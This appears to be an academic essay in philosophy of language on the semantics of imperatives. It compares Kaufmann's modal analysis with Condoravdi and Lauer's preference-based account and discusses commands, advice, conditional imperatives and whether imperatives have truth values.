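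A decision problem divides the worlds compatible with the common ground into mutually exclusive alternatives that together cover every case. Suppose the babysitter can close the door, leave it ajar or leave it wide open. Kaufmann and Kaufmann require the prejacent to be compatible with at least one alternative (realism) and incompatible with at least one (informativity). "Close the door" selects one alternative. "Don't leave it wide open" rules out one and leaves two, so it is a partial answer. "Leave through the keyhole" violates realism, and "close the door or don't" violates informativity. People do say "Stay or go!", but usually to tell someone to make up their mind, which is a different decision problem.

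The decision also has to be the addressee's, so the sympathetic remark about the rocks can't be an imperative. The speaker isn't helping the rock carrier decide anything.

That leaves the decisive standard. A standard is decisive if the participants take it to contain the criteria for solving the addressee's problem. Kaufmann and Kaufmann spell out three consequences:

- The addressee will try to find out, for each alternative, whether the standard requires it.
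- If the addressee comes to believe that the standard requires one of the alternatives, the addressee will aim to bring it about.
- If the speaker or the addressee thinks the standard might require something, that person has no effective preference against it. An effective preference is one that guides a person's choices once they have resolved the conflicts among their wishes.

Knowing a standard isn't enough without this condition. A sibling might know Grandma's rules perfectly and tell the babysitter, "By Grandma's rules you have to close the door, but nobody follows them." The babysitter has to decide whether to close the door, but neither of them thinks Grandma's rules settle the matter. "By Grandma's rules, close the door, but nobody follows them" is therefore bad. Jary and Kissine report Kaufmann's worry that, without the condition, "Get up!" might mean that you get up in the usual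 course of events. The speaker knows their own expectations, and both outcomes are open, but expectations aren't a standard for deciding what to do. The condition also rules out "Study logic. But I absolutely don't want you to", although it leaves open whether the standard has to consist of the speaker's own wishes.

The second consequence can hold even when parents give orders to teenagers who they know will ignore them. The presuppositions concern what the participants treat as given, and Kaufmann and Kaufmann allow that accepting something for the purposes of the conversation may be enough. A parent who says "Be home by seven" acts as if the order will guide the teenager, whatever the parent privately expects. Adding "but you won't be" produces the same clash as in the latrines example.

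Wishes such as "Get well!" fall under the other case. Nobody controls whether the addressee recovers, so there is no decision problem and the standard can't be decisive. The speaker must still know what the standard requires and think that both outcomes are possible. But these two conditions alone would allow "Get well!" to mean that recovery is the normal course of the illness, for the same reason that "Get up!" could have been read as a prediction. Kaufmann and Kaufmann set wishes aside. According to Jary and Kissine, Kaufmann's 2012 book rules out this reading by requiring the ordering source in these cases to reflect the speaker's preferences. This requirement gives the right meaning, but it has to be added separately.

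### Making it true and knowing that it is true

No part of this meaning is an act of commanding, so the command has to come from the hearer's reasoning. Suppose the parent says "close the door" and the babysitter accepts the presuppositions. The sentence claims that the standard requires the babysitter to close the door. The babysitter assumes that the parent isn't saying something the parent believes to be false, so the parent believes the claim. Perfect knowledge means that, for any relevant p:

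the speaker believes that the standard requires p if and only if the standard requires p

So the standard does require it. Since the standard is decisive, the babysitter now aims to close the door.

In Lewis's game, the Master's sentence becomes true by changing what is permissible. Kaufmann's speaker says something that everyone already assumes the speaker knows. Her order of explanation, in which the fact comes before the utterance, is clearly right for advice. A stranger who says "take the A-train" knows which train is fastest and doesn't make it the fastest by saying so. The same order seems wrong for commands, because there may be no requirement to close the door before the parent speaks, and so nothing for the parent to know.

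Kaufmann's solution is to choose an ordering source for commands that the speaker can hardly be wrong about. As Jary and Kissine explain it, the best worlds are those that conform to what the speaker commands. Charlow, in *Clause-Type, Force, and Normative Judgment in the Semantics of Imperatives*, suggests a similar reading, on which the imperative is about what is necessary in view of what the speaker says is necessary. Charlow's example is Louis XIV decreeing "You may not execute this peasant!" The executioner can't answer "Yes, I may", because the king can't be misinformed about his own decree. With such an ordering source, the speaker settles the facts by speaking and so knows them, which brings Kaufmann close to Lewis after all.

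The ordering source has to be what the speaker commands, not what the speaker has privately decided. Lauer imagines that A has authority over B and decides during a phone call that B should do something, but the line goes dead before she can say so. If A's decision were enough, B would now have an obligation without knowing it. It seems more accurate to say that A never got the chance to impose one. In Kamp's apple example, A couldn't take back the permission by claiming to have misreported it. Together, the two cases suggest that A has to speak to change what B must or may do, and that speaking is enough.

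The two accounts still differ over what happens if the addressee objects. In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) argues that conversations, unlike baseball games, tend to adjust so that whatever people say is acceptable. A batter who walks to first base after three balls doesn't make it four balls, but if a sentence needs a presupposition that is missing, the presupposition comes into existence at once, provided that nobody objects. The boundary of the permissible also shifts to suit the Master's words, provided that the Master is speaking to the subordinate and some shift would make the sentence true, but Lewis doesn't require the subordinate's consent.

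On Kaufmann's account, whether an imperative works as a command depends on what the participants presuppose, so the addressee's objection should matter. Suppose a train passenger says "Close the door, please" to a stranger. If the stranger gets up, both of them treat the request as settling what the stranger will do. If the stranger says "Close it yourself", they don't, and the stranger has no new obligation, which seems right. But a private who gives a sergeant the same answer must still obey the order. Kaufmann could reply that the sergeant's authority was already in the common ground and that one private can't remove it by objecting. That may be true, but it is harder to see how the participants can take a standard to be decisive when one of them openly refuses to be guided by it.

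### When a command conflicts with other wishes

Lewis's rule has a problem when a command conflicts with earlier ones. Suppose the parents have told the babysitter to keep the baby asleep and to break nothing, which leaves w1 and w5 permissible. If the latch is the loud one that wakes the baby, w1 and w2 are not accessible and six worlds remain. The babysitter can satisfy both instructions only in w5, where the door is open. Now a parent says "close the door". The intersection rule removes w5 and leaves only w1, which is not accessible, so the babysitter has no permissible course of action.

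Lewis blames the Master for this. A Master who at dawn orders a full day of carrying rocks, and by noon wants lighter work done instead, should first permit the lighter work and then command it. In the nursery example, the parent would first make it permissible to close the door, presumably by adding w3, where the baby wakes but nothing breaks, to the permissible worlds. The command would then remove w5. This works, but parents don't usually talk in two steps, and conflicts also arise when nobody has changed their mind. In *Practical Language*, Charlow (2011) describes a child whose parent says to keep promises and never to harm others. One day the child can avoid harming someone only by breaking a promise. Lewis's model then implies that nothing the child can do is permissible.

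A natural repair is to keep a list of what the parents have asked for and to use the list as an ordering source, which still picks out best worlds when none is perfect. Here is what each of the six worlds satisfies before and after the parent adds "door closed" to the list:

| World | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|
| w3 | nothing broken | door closed, nothing broken |
| w4 | none | door closed |
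| w5 | baby asleep, nothing broken | baby asleep, nothing broken |
| w6 | baby asleep | baby asleep |
| w7 | nothing broken | nothing broken |
| w8 | none | none |

Before the command, w5 is the only best world, so the babysitter must leave the door open. Afterwards, w3 and w5 are both best, as they were when all three wishes were on the list from the start, so the babysitter may close the door or leave it open. The parent's order only lifts the requirement to leave it open. Repeating the order won't help, since "door closed" is already on the list.

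Charlow proves that a new item on the list can break a tie between two worlds that satisfied exactly the same items before, but can't put either world ahead if each already satisfies an item that the other doesn't. The command works when the latch is quiet because w1 and w5 start out tied, and "door closed" puts w1 ahead. In the other case, neither world can move ahead because each still satisfies an item that the other doesn't, whatever is added.

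To make closing the door necessary, the parent has to rank it above the baby's sleep. One way to model this is to sort the worlds first by whether the door is closed, and to use the other wishes only to break ties. Sorting by the door leaves w3 and w4, and w3, where nothing breaks, ranks higher on the other wishes. The door is closed in w3, the only best world, so "close the door" is true. Charlow traces this use of a sequence of ordering sources to a suggestion by Kratzer, and considers it too clumsy to capture everything people mean by priority. The sequence ranks closing the door above the baby's sleep, but doesn't represent how much lost sleep would be acceptable to get the door closed.

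For Kaufmann, this means that an imperative conveys more than its prejacent. If the standard ranked w3 and w5 equally, "close the door" would be false, and a sincere speaker with perfect knowledge wouldn't say it. So the babysitter can infer that the parent cares more about the door than about the baby waking. The babysitter may instead suspect that the parent has forgotten about the latch. In that case the knowledge condition would fail, because the latch bears directly on the choice, and a sensible babysitter would reply, "But that will wake the baby!"

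### "You are obligated to close the door"

On Kaufmann's account, speakers can use imperatives only in contexts where "you must close the door" would itself issue a requirement. Lauer's curfew examples show that context alone does not make "must" performative. If it did, any sentence with the same truth condition should also issue a requirement in that context. But "You are obligated to be home by 7pm", "You are supposed to be home by 7pm" and "You are under an obligation to be home by 7pm" all sound like reminders of an existing curfew.

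Lauer first explores an explanation based on timing. "You are obligated" describes a state, as "you are asleep" does, and such a sentence may be true only if the state holds for as long as the speaker is talking. But if the utterance creates the obligation, the obligation can't begin before the utterance is finished. The sentence would then be false at every moment of the utterance except perhaps the last, so it couldn't make itself true.

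This explains why "obligated" fails, but it makes the success of "must" hard to explain. Perhaps "must" only needs the obligation to exist at some point during the utterance, even if that is the last moment. Lauer looked for independent evidence of such a difference in timing and found none. Contrary to what we would expect, grammatical form also doesn't separate the expressions that work like "must" from those that fail like "obligated". "You are now allowed to enter the building" has the same grammatical form as "you are obligated", yet it can grant permission. The German modal *sollen* has the same form as "must", yet some linguists think it can't issue orders.

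Lauer's own proposal is that the performative "must" is about the speaker's preferences. A parent who says "You have to be home by 7pm" asserts that the child is home by seven in every world that best satisfies what the parent wants. By asserting this, the parent becomes publicly committed to believing it. Anyone committed to that belief is also committed to preferring that the child be home by seven. Lauer then defines authority in terms of such commitments:

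a person has authority over p if and only if p is obligatory whenever that person is publicly committed to preferring p

The parent has this authority over the curfew, so the child now has the obligation. "I want you to be home by 7pm" can have the same effect when a parent says it. "You are under an obligation" can only be about obligations and never expresses a preference, so it can't create an obligation in this way. Lauer accepts that the distinction may not be sharp, since some speakers can imagine imposing a curfew with "You are required to be home by 7pm".

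This also explains the apple and phone call examples. Only the public commitment counts, so A can't escape it by saying that the words didn't reflect what A really wanted, and A makes no commitment if the line goes dead before A speaks. Lauer notes that a variant of Kaufmann's theory, in which "Be home by 7pm!" expresses a claim about the speaker's preferences, could use the same explanation. I think that is the most promising repair for orders, but it has a drawback.

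The meaning of "must" now contributes only the preference, which becomes an obligation because of the relationship between parent and child. Advice also needs a separate explanation, since the stranger who recommends the A-train may have no preference about whether the listener takes it.

### "Who are you to say?"

Charlow's *Practical Language* argues that the knowledge condition describes the wrong kind of authority. Someone who makes the laws can say, "I've discovered that the law does not forbid jaywalking. So, don't jaywalk." The same person could also admit to not knowing whether the law forbids jaywalking, and forbid it just to be safe. The speaker doesn't know of a law against jaywalking in either case, and in the first case knows there isn't one. Charlow regards these cases as typical. A speaker who already knew of the requirement would use an imperative only to bring it to the addressee's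 attention.

Kaufmann could reply that the standard is what the lawgiver commands, which the lawgiver does know, and that the law then changes to match. Charlow anticipates this and answers first that it isn't Kaufmann's theory, because she takes the speaker to know about the very standard that the imperative concerns. This doesn't seem decisive, since the lawgiver's commands can play both roles and the law can be a third thing that depends on them. Charlow's second answer is that the reply has no advantage over saying that imperatives propose new requirements. This is a serious objection for commands, because if we need a principle that turns the lawgiver's words into law anyway, the claim about necessity may explain nothing further. The claim explains more about advice, where the speaker isn't creating a requirement, and about the inferences that imperatives share with "must" sentences.

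Charlow agrees that imperatives presuppose authority, but thinks it is authority to change what is required. A speaker can say, "If I'm not overstepping my authority, please leave the premises immediately!" A child who hears "Go to your room!" from the wrong person can answer, "Hey, wait a minute! That's not up to you! You're not my mom!" Linguists use "Hey, wait a minute" to test for presuppositions, because it is a natural way to object to something a speaker has taken for granted. Here the child objects that the speaker has no authority to give the order, not that the speaker is badly informed.

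Kaufmann's conditions can handle this better than Charlow suggests, because "Who are you to say?" can be an objection to different things. Someone who says it to a stranger recommending the A-train is asking how the stranger knows, which challenges the knowledge condition. A child who says it may grant that the speaker knows exactly what they want but deny that this settles where the child goes, which challenges the decisiveness of the standard. But neither condition gives the speaker the power to create obligations, so the case of the sergeant and the reluctant private remains a problem.

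Jary and Kissine use a similar reply against Kaufmann. In an example from her book, someone answers "Go home immediately!" with "you are in no position to give me orders". Jary and Kissine argue that without that authority there is no command, so it is false that the addressee goes home in all the worlds that best conform to what the speaker commands. "That's not true" should then be just as good a reply, but it isn't. However, people generally can't use "That's not true" to deny a presupposition, such as the one in "The baby is asleep again" that the baby was asleep before, and Kaufmann can say that the speaker's authority is also presupposed.

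Their argument about lying is harder to answer. Kaufmann compares commands with "I'm hungry", since the speaker is also best placed to know whether that is true. "That's not true" is an odd reply to it on its own, but she accepts "That's not true. You are lying", which questions the speaker's honesty, not their knowledge. Nobody can answer "Close the door!" this way. Yet Kaufmann needs the assumption that speakers say what they believe, because without it the babysitter has no reason to accept that the standard requires a closed door. Under that assumption, accusing the parent of lying ought to make sense as a reply to the command.

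She can partly answer this objection for commands. If the standard is what the speaker commands, someone with the authority to give an order can't falsely claim to be giving it, so the order can't be a lie. This answer doesn't work for advice. Suppose a malicious stranger tells a tourist "Take the A-train", knowing that it goes the wrong way. On the modal analysis, the stranger has knowingly said something false. A tourist who sees through this might say "You're trying to trick me", but "That's not true" would still be a strange reply.

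## Whose wishes count: speaker endorsement and advice

"Study logic. But I absolutely don't want you to" sounds bizarre because the speaker seems to support studying logic and then withdraw that support. Linguists call this support speaker endorsement, and a sentence with "should" doesn't always carry it. Kaufmann's example "Read that book, but on no account would I want you to do this" is unacceptable. It becomes acceptable if the first half is "According to the guidelines you should read that book", because the speaker is then only reporting what the guidelines require.

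A speaker can use an imperative to give disinterested advice, without expressing a wish of their own. A New Yorker who tells a stranger "Take the A-train" may have no wishes about where the stranger goes. Kaufmann and Kaufmann point out that "I want you to take the bus" is no substitute for "Take the bus" when someone has asked for directions. It would also be strange for a host casually passing the plate to say "I want you to have another cookie" instead of "Have another cookie".

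Even so, a disinterested adviser can't openly oppose what they recommend. Roberts, in *Conditional plans and imperatives*, marks "Take the A-train" as bad when the speaker adds "But I don't want you to do this". So the speaker of an imperative doesn't have to want the thing done, but apparently can't be against it. Theories of imperatives differ over which of these two observations they treat as basic.

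### Imperatives as public preferences

Cleo Condoravdi and Sven Lauer (2012), in *Imperatives: meaning and illocutionary force*, start from the speaker's preference. Like Kaufmann, they assume a hidden operator that turns the prejacent into a proposition with a truth value, but the operator is about the speaker:

"close the door" is true in w if and only if, in w, the speaker is publicly committed to an effective preference for the addressee closing the door

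To say what an effective preference is, they first define a preference structure. This is a set of propositions with a ranking, which may leave some of them unranked relative to each other. A person has several such structures at once, for example one for desires, one for moral principles and one for obligations, and they can conflict. Before acting, the person has to combine them into a single effective structure. Kaufmann and Kaufmann state the two conditions that it has to meet:

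- Realism: the person's information doesn't rule out any proposition in the structure.
- Consistency: if some of the propositions can't all be true together, given the person's information, then the person ranks at least one of these above another.

Realism here is a condition on preferences. Another condition, also called realism, relates a prejacent to a decision problem. An effective preference is a proposition that nothing else in the effective structure outranks.

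In the nursery with the loud latch, closing the door is bound to wake the baby. The parent wants the door closed, the baby asleep and nothing broken. These can stay unranked as mere wishes, but an effective structure has to rank the first two because they conflict. If the parent decides that the door matters more, the effective preferences are that the door is closed and that nothing is broken. The parent still wishes for the baby to stay asleep, but that wish no longer guides the choice. Effective preferences can never conflict, because consistency would require the person to rank them, and the lower-ranked one would then not be an effective preference.

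A public commitment to a preference is a commitment to act as though one has it. With this in place, Condoravdi and Lauer can explain why uttering an imperative makes it true:

1. Anyone who utters a sentence that expresses a proposition becomes publicly committed to believing it.
2. "Close the door" expresses the proposition that the speaker is publicly committed to preferring that the addressee close the door. So the parent who says it is publicly committed to believing that they have this commitment.
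3. Anyone publicly committed to believing that they have such a commitment does have it.
4. The parent therefore has the commitment, which is what the sentence says.

The third step is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Someone who announces in a meeting that they stand behind a plan can't later claim they were mistaken about standing behind it. The explanation also doesn't need Kaufmann's condition that the speaker has perfect knowledge of a standard, since the speaker creates the relevant fact by speaking.

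At this point the babysitter has no obligation. The obligation comes from the parent's authority, as in Lauer's later account of "must", and the same imperative from a speaker without authority is only a request or a plea. Condoravdi and Lauer think this is an advantage, because they think the obligations that orders create are a fact about social life, not about the imperative form.

Kaufmann and Kaufmann accept that on this account nobody can use an imperative to say something false. They are less sure what stops people from using one to say something everybody already knows. "As we all know, I absolutely want you to leave" is an acceptable reminder, but "As we all know, leave!" is not. If "leave!" means that the speaker is committed to a preference, and the speaker made that commitment an hour ago, the imperative should work as a reminder too.

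### Lies, contradictory wishes and concessions

Condoravdi and Lauer's account does best with the objection about lying, which is a weak point of Kaufmann's account. If A says "I want you to give me an aspirin", B can answer, "No, you don't, you are lying." But if A says "Give me an aspirin!", B can't answer "You are lying, you don't want me to give you one" or "I don't believe you". Condoravdi and Lauer explain that "I want you to" describes a state of mind that A may not be in, while the imperative is only about A's public commitment. A makes that commitment just by saying the words, so A can't fake it. They call this automatic sincerity and compare it to "I order you to administer this drug", where "You didn't just order me to" would be just as odd a reply.

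They extend this to malicious advice. Suppose A asks how to get to San Francisco, and a speaker who wants to mislead A replies "Take the Southbound train!", though that train goes the wrong way. A will falsely infer that the train goes to San Francisco, but the imperative itself is true because the speaker wants A to take it. So the speaker has misled A without lying. This seems right, and it explains why "You're trying to trick me" is a better reply than "That's not true".

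Condoravdi and Lauer's most surprising evidence comes from contradictory wishes. Someone can want it to rain so that a picnic gets cancelled and also want it to stay dry so that they can go hiking, and it makes sense to admit to both. But someone who says "Please, rain tomorrow so the picnic gets cancelled!" and then "Please, don't rain tomorrow so I can go hiking!" sounds as if they keep changing their mind. The reason can't be practical, since neither wish will affect the weather. On their account, each imperative commits the speaker to an effective preference, and effective preferences have to be compatible, so the second imperative can only revise the first. Similarly, a parent who orders "Stay inside all day!" and later gives permission by saying "Okay, go outside and play in the afternoon!" has changed the order.

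Kaufmann could reply that the two wishes contradict each other on her analysis too. If it rains in all the best worlds, and there are any best worlds, it can't stay dry in all of them. But the wishes contradict each other only if both imperatives have the same ordering source. Since her ordering source comes from the context, the first wish could be relative to what the speaker wants as a reluctant picnicker and the second to what they want as a hiker. For actions, the requirement that the standard be decisive should prevent such a switch. She doesn't have that requirement for wishes about the weather, so she would have to add something to prevent the switch there.

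Condoravdi and Lauer also explain why wishes normally need an outcome that the addressee can't control. "Get a lot of work done on the train!" sounds like an exhortation, whatever the speaker intended. An effective preference is one that the speaker will act on, so telling someone about it tends to put pressure on them if they could bring the outcome about. The imperative comes across as a mere wish only if they can't.

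The account must also explain why imperatives can't be used to make promises. A speaker who says "Be at the airport at noon!" may offer a lift, but can't use the sentence to promise to get the addressee there. Nor can someone say "Be in the conference room in three minutes!" to get the addressee to sit still and be carried. An effective preference doesn't rule out either use, because people often fulfil their preferences themselves. Condoravdi and Lauer therefore add the condition that the speaker considers it possible and desirable not to have to do anything further. This condition plays the same role as Kaufmann's presuppositions, so their account also needs an extra stipulation.

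Concessions show why the preference has to be effective. A parent who gives in and says "OK, go to Paris then since you want it so much!" can't add "But, don't forget, I don't want you to", though "I didn't want you to" is fine. After "OK, go through this door", a speaker can even add "I wish you would not". Condoravdi and Lauer explain that the speaker still has the old desire but no longer acts on it. "Wish" can express a desire that the speaker has given up on, while "want" usually can't.

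Condoravdi and Lauer used concessions against an earlier condition of Kaufmann's, which required that the speaker's wishes not favour the opposite of the prejacent, as the exasperated parent's do. In the version that Kaufmann and Kaufmann defend, a speaker only has to lack an effective preference against what the standard might require, and the parent meets this condition. The modal analysis can therefore handle concessions, but only by using Condoravdi and Lauer's own distinction between effective preferences and mere desires. Kaufmann adds in a survey that people disagree about "but I don't want you to" for the same reason, since some hear "want" as a mere desire and accept it.

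### Advice from someone who doesn't care

Disinterested advice is harder for Condoravdi and Lauer, because they have to attribute a preference to a speaker who seems to have none. They propose a principle called cooperation by default. If you don't care whether someone achieves a goal that has come up in the conversation, you act as though you prefer that they achieve it. You add the goal to your effective structure without ranking it above anything already there.

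When the stranger asks about Harlem, the New Yorker adds "the stranger reaches Harlem" in this way. If no other preference of the New Yorker's outranks this one, it becomes an effective preference, and so does the stranger's taking the A-train as the means to it. The stranger can infer from "Take the A-train" that the A-train goes to Harlem, because that would explain the preference. The New Yorker doesn't have to come along, because the adopted goal doesn't outrank the New Yorker's own preferences, such as not going to Harlem without a reason.

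The principle correctly predicts that an adviser who says "Take the train" can't continue with "I wish you would not", even though someone making a concession can. If the adviser preferred that the stranger not take the train, either the adviser would never have adopted the stranger's goal or that goal would lead to some other route.

For Kaufmann, an adviser doesn't have to adopt the stranger's preference, because the ordering source is the stranger's own goals. She needs the presuppositions only to explain why the adviser can't be against the action. Condoravdi and Lauer show why this needs explaining with a conversation about getting into a building. "Officially, you are not allowed to but just go through this door" is acceptable, and so is "The only way is through this door. But I don't want you to go through it". "I don't want you to but just go through this door" is not. The speaker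 gives the same information about the route each time, so that information can't be what conflicts with the speaker's wishes.

Condoravdi and Lauer argue that Kaufmann faces a dilemma. Her 2012 book requires the speaker and addressee to consider the ordering source "the relevant criteria" for the decision. If this means that the speaker wants the addressee to follow those criteria, disinterested advice is as much of a problem for her as for them. If it means less, it doesn't rule out adding "but I don't want you to". The later requirement that the speaker have no effective preference against the prejacent avoids both problems, since someone who doesn't care has no preference against it. But it stipulates the fact to be explained, which Condoravdi and Lauer at least derive from a general rule of conversation.

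I still find Kaufmann's account of advice more natural. The New Yorker's reply is about the subway and the stranger's plans, and the only reason to attribute even a faint preference to the New Yorker seems to be that the theory requires one. Which account is right affects a philosophical debate about whether advising someone means directing them or telling them something relevant to their decision. In *Thinking Together*, Habgood-Coote (2024) says the best evidence that advice is directive comes from bare imperatives such as "Water your seedlings after you plant them!" If Kaufmann is right, this evidence is weak, because the imperative itself expresses a proposition about what the gardener's goals require.

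Indifferent speakers are a problem for both theories. Von Fintel (2016), in *How to do conditional things with words*, discusses imperatives that challenge speaker endorsement. A passenger might tell a driver, "Go right! Go left! I don't care!" The passenger can't have effective preferences for both turns, and the driver can't turn both ways in all the best worlds. A defender of either theory can reply that the passenger is listing options, so the utterance is really one imperative with the prejacent "you go right or you go left". The passenger does endorse that, since the list excludes other options, such as stopping in the middle of the junction.

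### Imperatives with an if-clause

Both theories also have to cover conditional imperatives, such as "If it's hot, open the window". The simplest treatment adds "it's hot" to the modal base of the imperative operator itself, as in the earlier explanation of "So open the window". Kaufmann and Kaufmann use a slightly different structure. They leave the imperative operator alone and assume a second unpronounced modal, outside it, which the if-clause restricts:

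□[it's hot] (IMP [you open the window])

The box is an epistemic necessity modal, meaning that what follows it holds in every world compatible with someone's information. IMP is the imperative operator. The sentence is true if and only if "open the window" is true in every reasonably normal world that is compatible with the information and in which it is hot. The normality requirement excludes worlds where, say, there is a swarm of wasps outside.

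In the window example, this gives the same result as the simpler treatment. The facts in any hot world include the heat, so the imperative operator, evaluated there, ranges over only hot worlds, and the window is open in the best of them. The conditional places no requirement on mild worlds.

Yang (2021) uses the distribution of the Mandarin word *ruguo* ("if") to argue that conditionals about what is required can occur with or without the covert epistemic modal. The simpler structure, without the modal, may therefore exist too.

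Charlow objects to any account on which the conditional makes a claim about every world where the if-clause is true, because such an account gets wrong what it is to be best, given a condition. Suppose that one of a hotel's two staircases will fill with smoke in a fire, and nobody can tell which. "If the alarm goes off, stay in your room" is good advice. But in every world where the alarm goes off, one staircase is clear, and the guest would do better to walk down it. If the ordering source is only the wish to get out unharmed and quickly, staying isn't best in any of those worlds, so on such an account the advice is false.

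Kaufmann could add a rule against risking smoke to the ordering source, which would make staying best in every case. This works, but someone has to weigh the risk before writing the rule. A better theory would derive the advice from the guest's goals and ignorance. Plain imperatives have the same problem, since the hotel's "Stay in your room!" is good advice during the fire for the same reason.

### "So don't even think about it"

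Conditionals about goals seemed to offer the best evidence for tying imperatives to the speaker's wishes. Suppose B is considering semantics but hates logic. A can say, "If you want to do semantics, you have to study logic," and conclude, "So don't even think about it." But if A says, "If you want to do semantics, study logic," the same conclusion is odd. Condoravdi and Lauer presented this contrast in *Conditional imperatives and endorsement* (2017) and argued that it favours their account over Kaufmann's.

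Their explanation, as Kaufmann and Kaufmann report it, relies on cooperation by default. By using the imperative, A takes on B's possible goal of doing semantics and signals that neither the goal nor the means conflicts with A's own preferences. "Don't even think about it" then expresses a preference against the goal. "You have to study logic" only states what semantics requires, so A can still oppose the goal.

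Kaufmann and Kaufmann test this by removing the conflict. Suppose A thinks studying logic is good for anybody and is delighted that B would have to study it to do semantics. A can say, "If you want to do semantics, you have to study logic. So yeah, do semantics." If A says "study logic" instead of "you have to study logic", the encouragement is as odd as the discouragement was. Conflicting preferences can't explain this, because A now favours both the goal and the means. The same thing happens without an if-clause. When A wants to have a dinner at home and B answers "Buy a bigger dining table", B can't conclude with "So forget about it" or with "So yeah, host that dinner", even if B has long wanted A to replace the table.

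They conclude that the problem is with advice about whether to do something, be it for or against, and they explain it by the decision problem that an imperative presupposes. An if-clause can affect what a conditional presupposes. "If we get home late, we'll have to clean the litter box" presupposes that the speaker has a litter box, but "If we buy a cat, we'll have to clean the litter box" doesn't, because buying a cat would normally involve getting one. An if-clause can affect the presupposed decision problem in the same way. If A asks how to spend some money, and B answers "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger dining table", the problem of what to do with the money already exists, and the if-clause narrows it to worlds where A wants to host. In other cases the if-clause introduces the problem, so a traveller can make sense of "If you ever fly in, don't take an illegal taxi" without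 having thought about taxis before.

Now suppose the decision is whether B should do semantics. It has two alternatives, doing semantics and not doing it. The if-clause removes every world where B doesn't want to do semantics. Strictly speaking, B could want to do semantics and never do it, but Condoravdi and Lauer (2016) take "want" in such conditionals to report a preference that guides action, so Kaufmann and Kaufmann ignore the difference. Here is what the imperative can then contribute to each decision:

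| Decision | Alternatives left after the if-clause | What "study logic" rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to do semantics | Doing semantics | Nothing |
| Whether to study logic | Studying logic, not studying logic | Not studying logic |

An imperative must rule out at least one alternative and leave at least one open. When only one alternative is left, no prejacent can do both. "If you want to do semantics, study logic" can therefore answer the question of what to study, but it can't help someone decide whether to do semantics. Following it with "so" signals that it did help with that decision, and the conversation breaks down. "You have to study logic" doesn't presuppose a decision problem, so a speaker can use it to describe what a life in semantics would be like and compare that with the alternative.

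This predicts that the oddity disappears if the speaker doesn't present the imperative as a reason, and it does. B can follow "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger dining table" with "But I would advise against it", or even "But don't host it". If conflicting preferences were the problem, "but" should be no better than "so", because B's preferences are the same in both cases. I think this is stronger evidence than the encouragement example, where "so yeah, do semantics" might be odd simply because nobody has mentioned that logic is a good thing.

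Kaufmann and Kaufmann concede that their description of "so" and "but" is informal and needs a proper theory of how sentences in a conversation support or oppose each other. Their evidence is their own judgements about a few conversations, and they report no experiment. Condoravdi and Lauer don't appear to have published a reply.

They could accept the explanation without giving up their account, since an operator about the speaker's preferences could also presuppose a decision problem. Kaufmann and Kaufmann mention this option themselves. The semantics example is therefore good evidence that imperatives presuppose a decision problem, and it removes an argument for "I prefer", but it doesn't show whether the operator means "must" or "I prefer".

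### Conditional preferences

Kaufmann and Kaufmann also argue that Condoravdi and Lauer's account doesn't extend well to conditional imperatives in general. One problem concerns fallback plans. A friend says, "Don't quit your job," and adds, "But if you really can't stand it anymore, do it politely at least." This is sensible advice, but on Condoravdi and Lauer's account, a speaker who is committed to preferring that something not happen can't consistently recommend it under a condition. Someone who quits politely still quits, so the friend should be contradicting themselves. On the modal analysis, the two pieces of advice are compatible, because "don't quit" is about the best worlds overall and "do it politely" is about the best of the worlds where the addressee quits.

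The other, more technical problem comes from the covert epistemic modal that Condoravdi and Lauer also put outside the imperative operator. Because of it, "If you want to host the dinner, buy a bigger table" commits the speaker to believing that either the addressee doesn't want to host or the speaker is publicly committed to preferring a bigger table. A speaker who doesn't know whether the addressee wants to host therefore doesn't know whether they themselves have that commitment. Kaufmann and Kaufmann find this hard to accept, because a commitment that the speaker doesn't know about is hardly public. They note that in 2011 Condoravdi and Lauer held that anyone with such a commitment is also committed to believing that they have it. That principle would have excluded this case, but the 2017 paper drops it. Kaufmann and Kaufmann suggest that it might help to say that the commitment starts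 only once the condition is met, though nobody has worked this out in detail.

On Kaufmann's analysis, the speaker can be uncertain without any such puzzle. The speaker may not know whether the addressee should buy a table, because they don't know whether the addressee wants to host, but they do know what the addressee should do if the addressee does want to host. Kaufmann and Kaufmann describe this as unconditionally endorsing a conditional claim about what is best.

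Conditionals also suggest that endorsement doesn't have to come from the meaning of a particular word. Dunaway and Silk observe in *Whither Anankastics?* that people sometimes accept a conditional such as "If you want sugar in your soup, you ought to ask the waiter", accept its if-clause, and still resist the conclusion. The resistance is easier to see when the goal is worse. We can agree that a burglar who wants to get into the house should use the back window, and that the burglar does want to get in, and still not want to say "So you should use the back window."

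Condoravdi (2015), in *Factual detachment and speaker endorsement*, argues that the inference is valid anyway. The conclusion sounds wrong because "should" on its own suggests that the speaker is in favour, while "should" in the conditional doesn't. She attributes this suggestion to how people use the sentence in conversation. Kaufmann and Kaufmann cite a related example, "You should go to Paris, but in fact, I think this is not advisable", which is odd even though nobody thinks "should" means "I prefer". They propose that when no other rules or goals are salient, hearers assume the kind of context an imperative would need.

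This helps Kaufmann, because it shows that a modal can convey endorsement without a built-in speaker preference. But a speaker can cancel the endorsement that "should" conveys by mentioning the guidelines, and can't do this with an imperative. Someone who says "If you want to get into the house, use the back window" already sounds like they are helping the burglar.

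## The objection that commands are neither true nor false

Whether the hidden operator means "must" or "I prefer", it makes "close the door" express something true or false. Frege denied that the question of truth even arises for commands, and many linguists agree with him. Here is their objection as an argument:

1. If a sentence expresses a proposition, people can call it true or false.
2. If a sentence expresses a proposition, people can also believe that proposition, give it a probability, and want it to be true.
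3. Nobody can call "close the door" true or false.
4. Nobody can believe "close the door", give it a probability, or want it to be true.
5. So "close the door" doesn't express a proposition.

The premises about talk (1 and 3) are enough for the conclusion, and so are the premises about thought (2 and 4). A defender of the modal analysis therefore has to answer both pairs.

### What "that's not true" tests

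Kaufmann accepts that nobody can call "close the door" true or false, but denies that this shows anything about its content. On her view, people use "That's not true" to reject assertions, so when it fails as a reply to "close the door", we learn only that the speaker didn't assert anything.

Other sentences support her. As Charlow points out, if someone says "I promise to be at your party", the host can't answer "No, you don't" or "That's false". Yet most semanticists now think the sentence expresses an ordinary proposition, that the speaker promises to be there.

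Modal sentences can also be impossible to contradict. When Louis XIV decrees "You may not execute this peasant", the executioner can't reply "Yes, I may". But if a guard who has only heard a rumour of the decree says the same words to the executioner, "Yes, I may, the king has changed his mind" is a sensible reply. The sentence means the same thing both times, so the failed reply to the king can't show that the sentence lacks a truth value.

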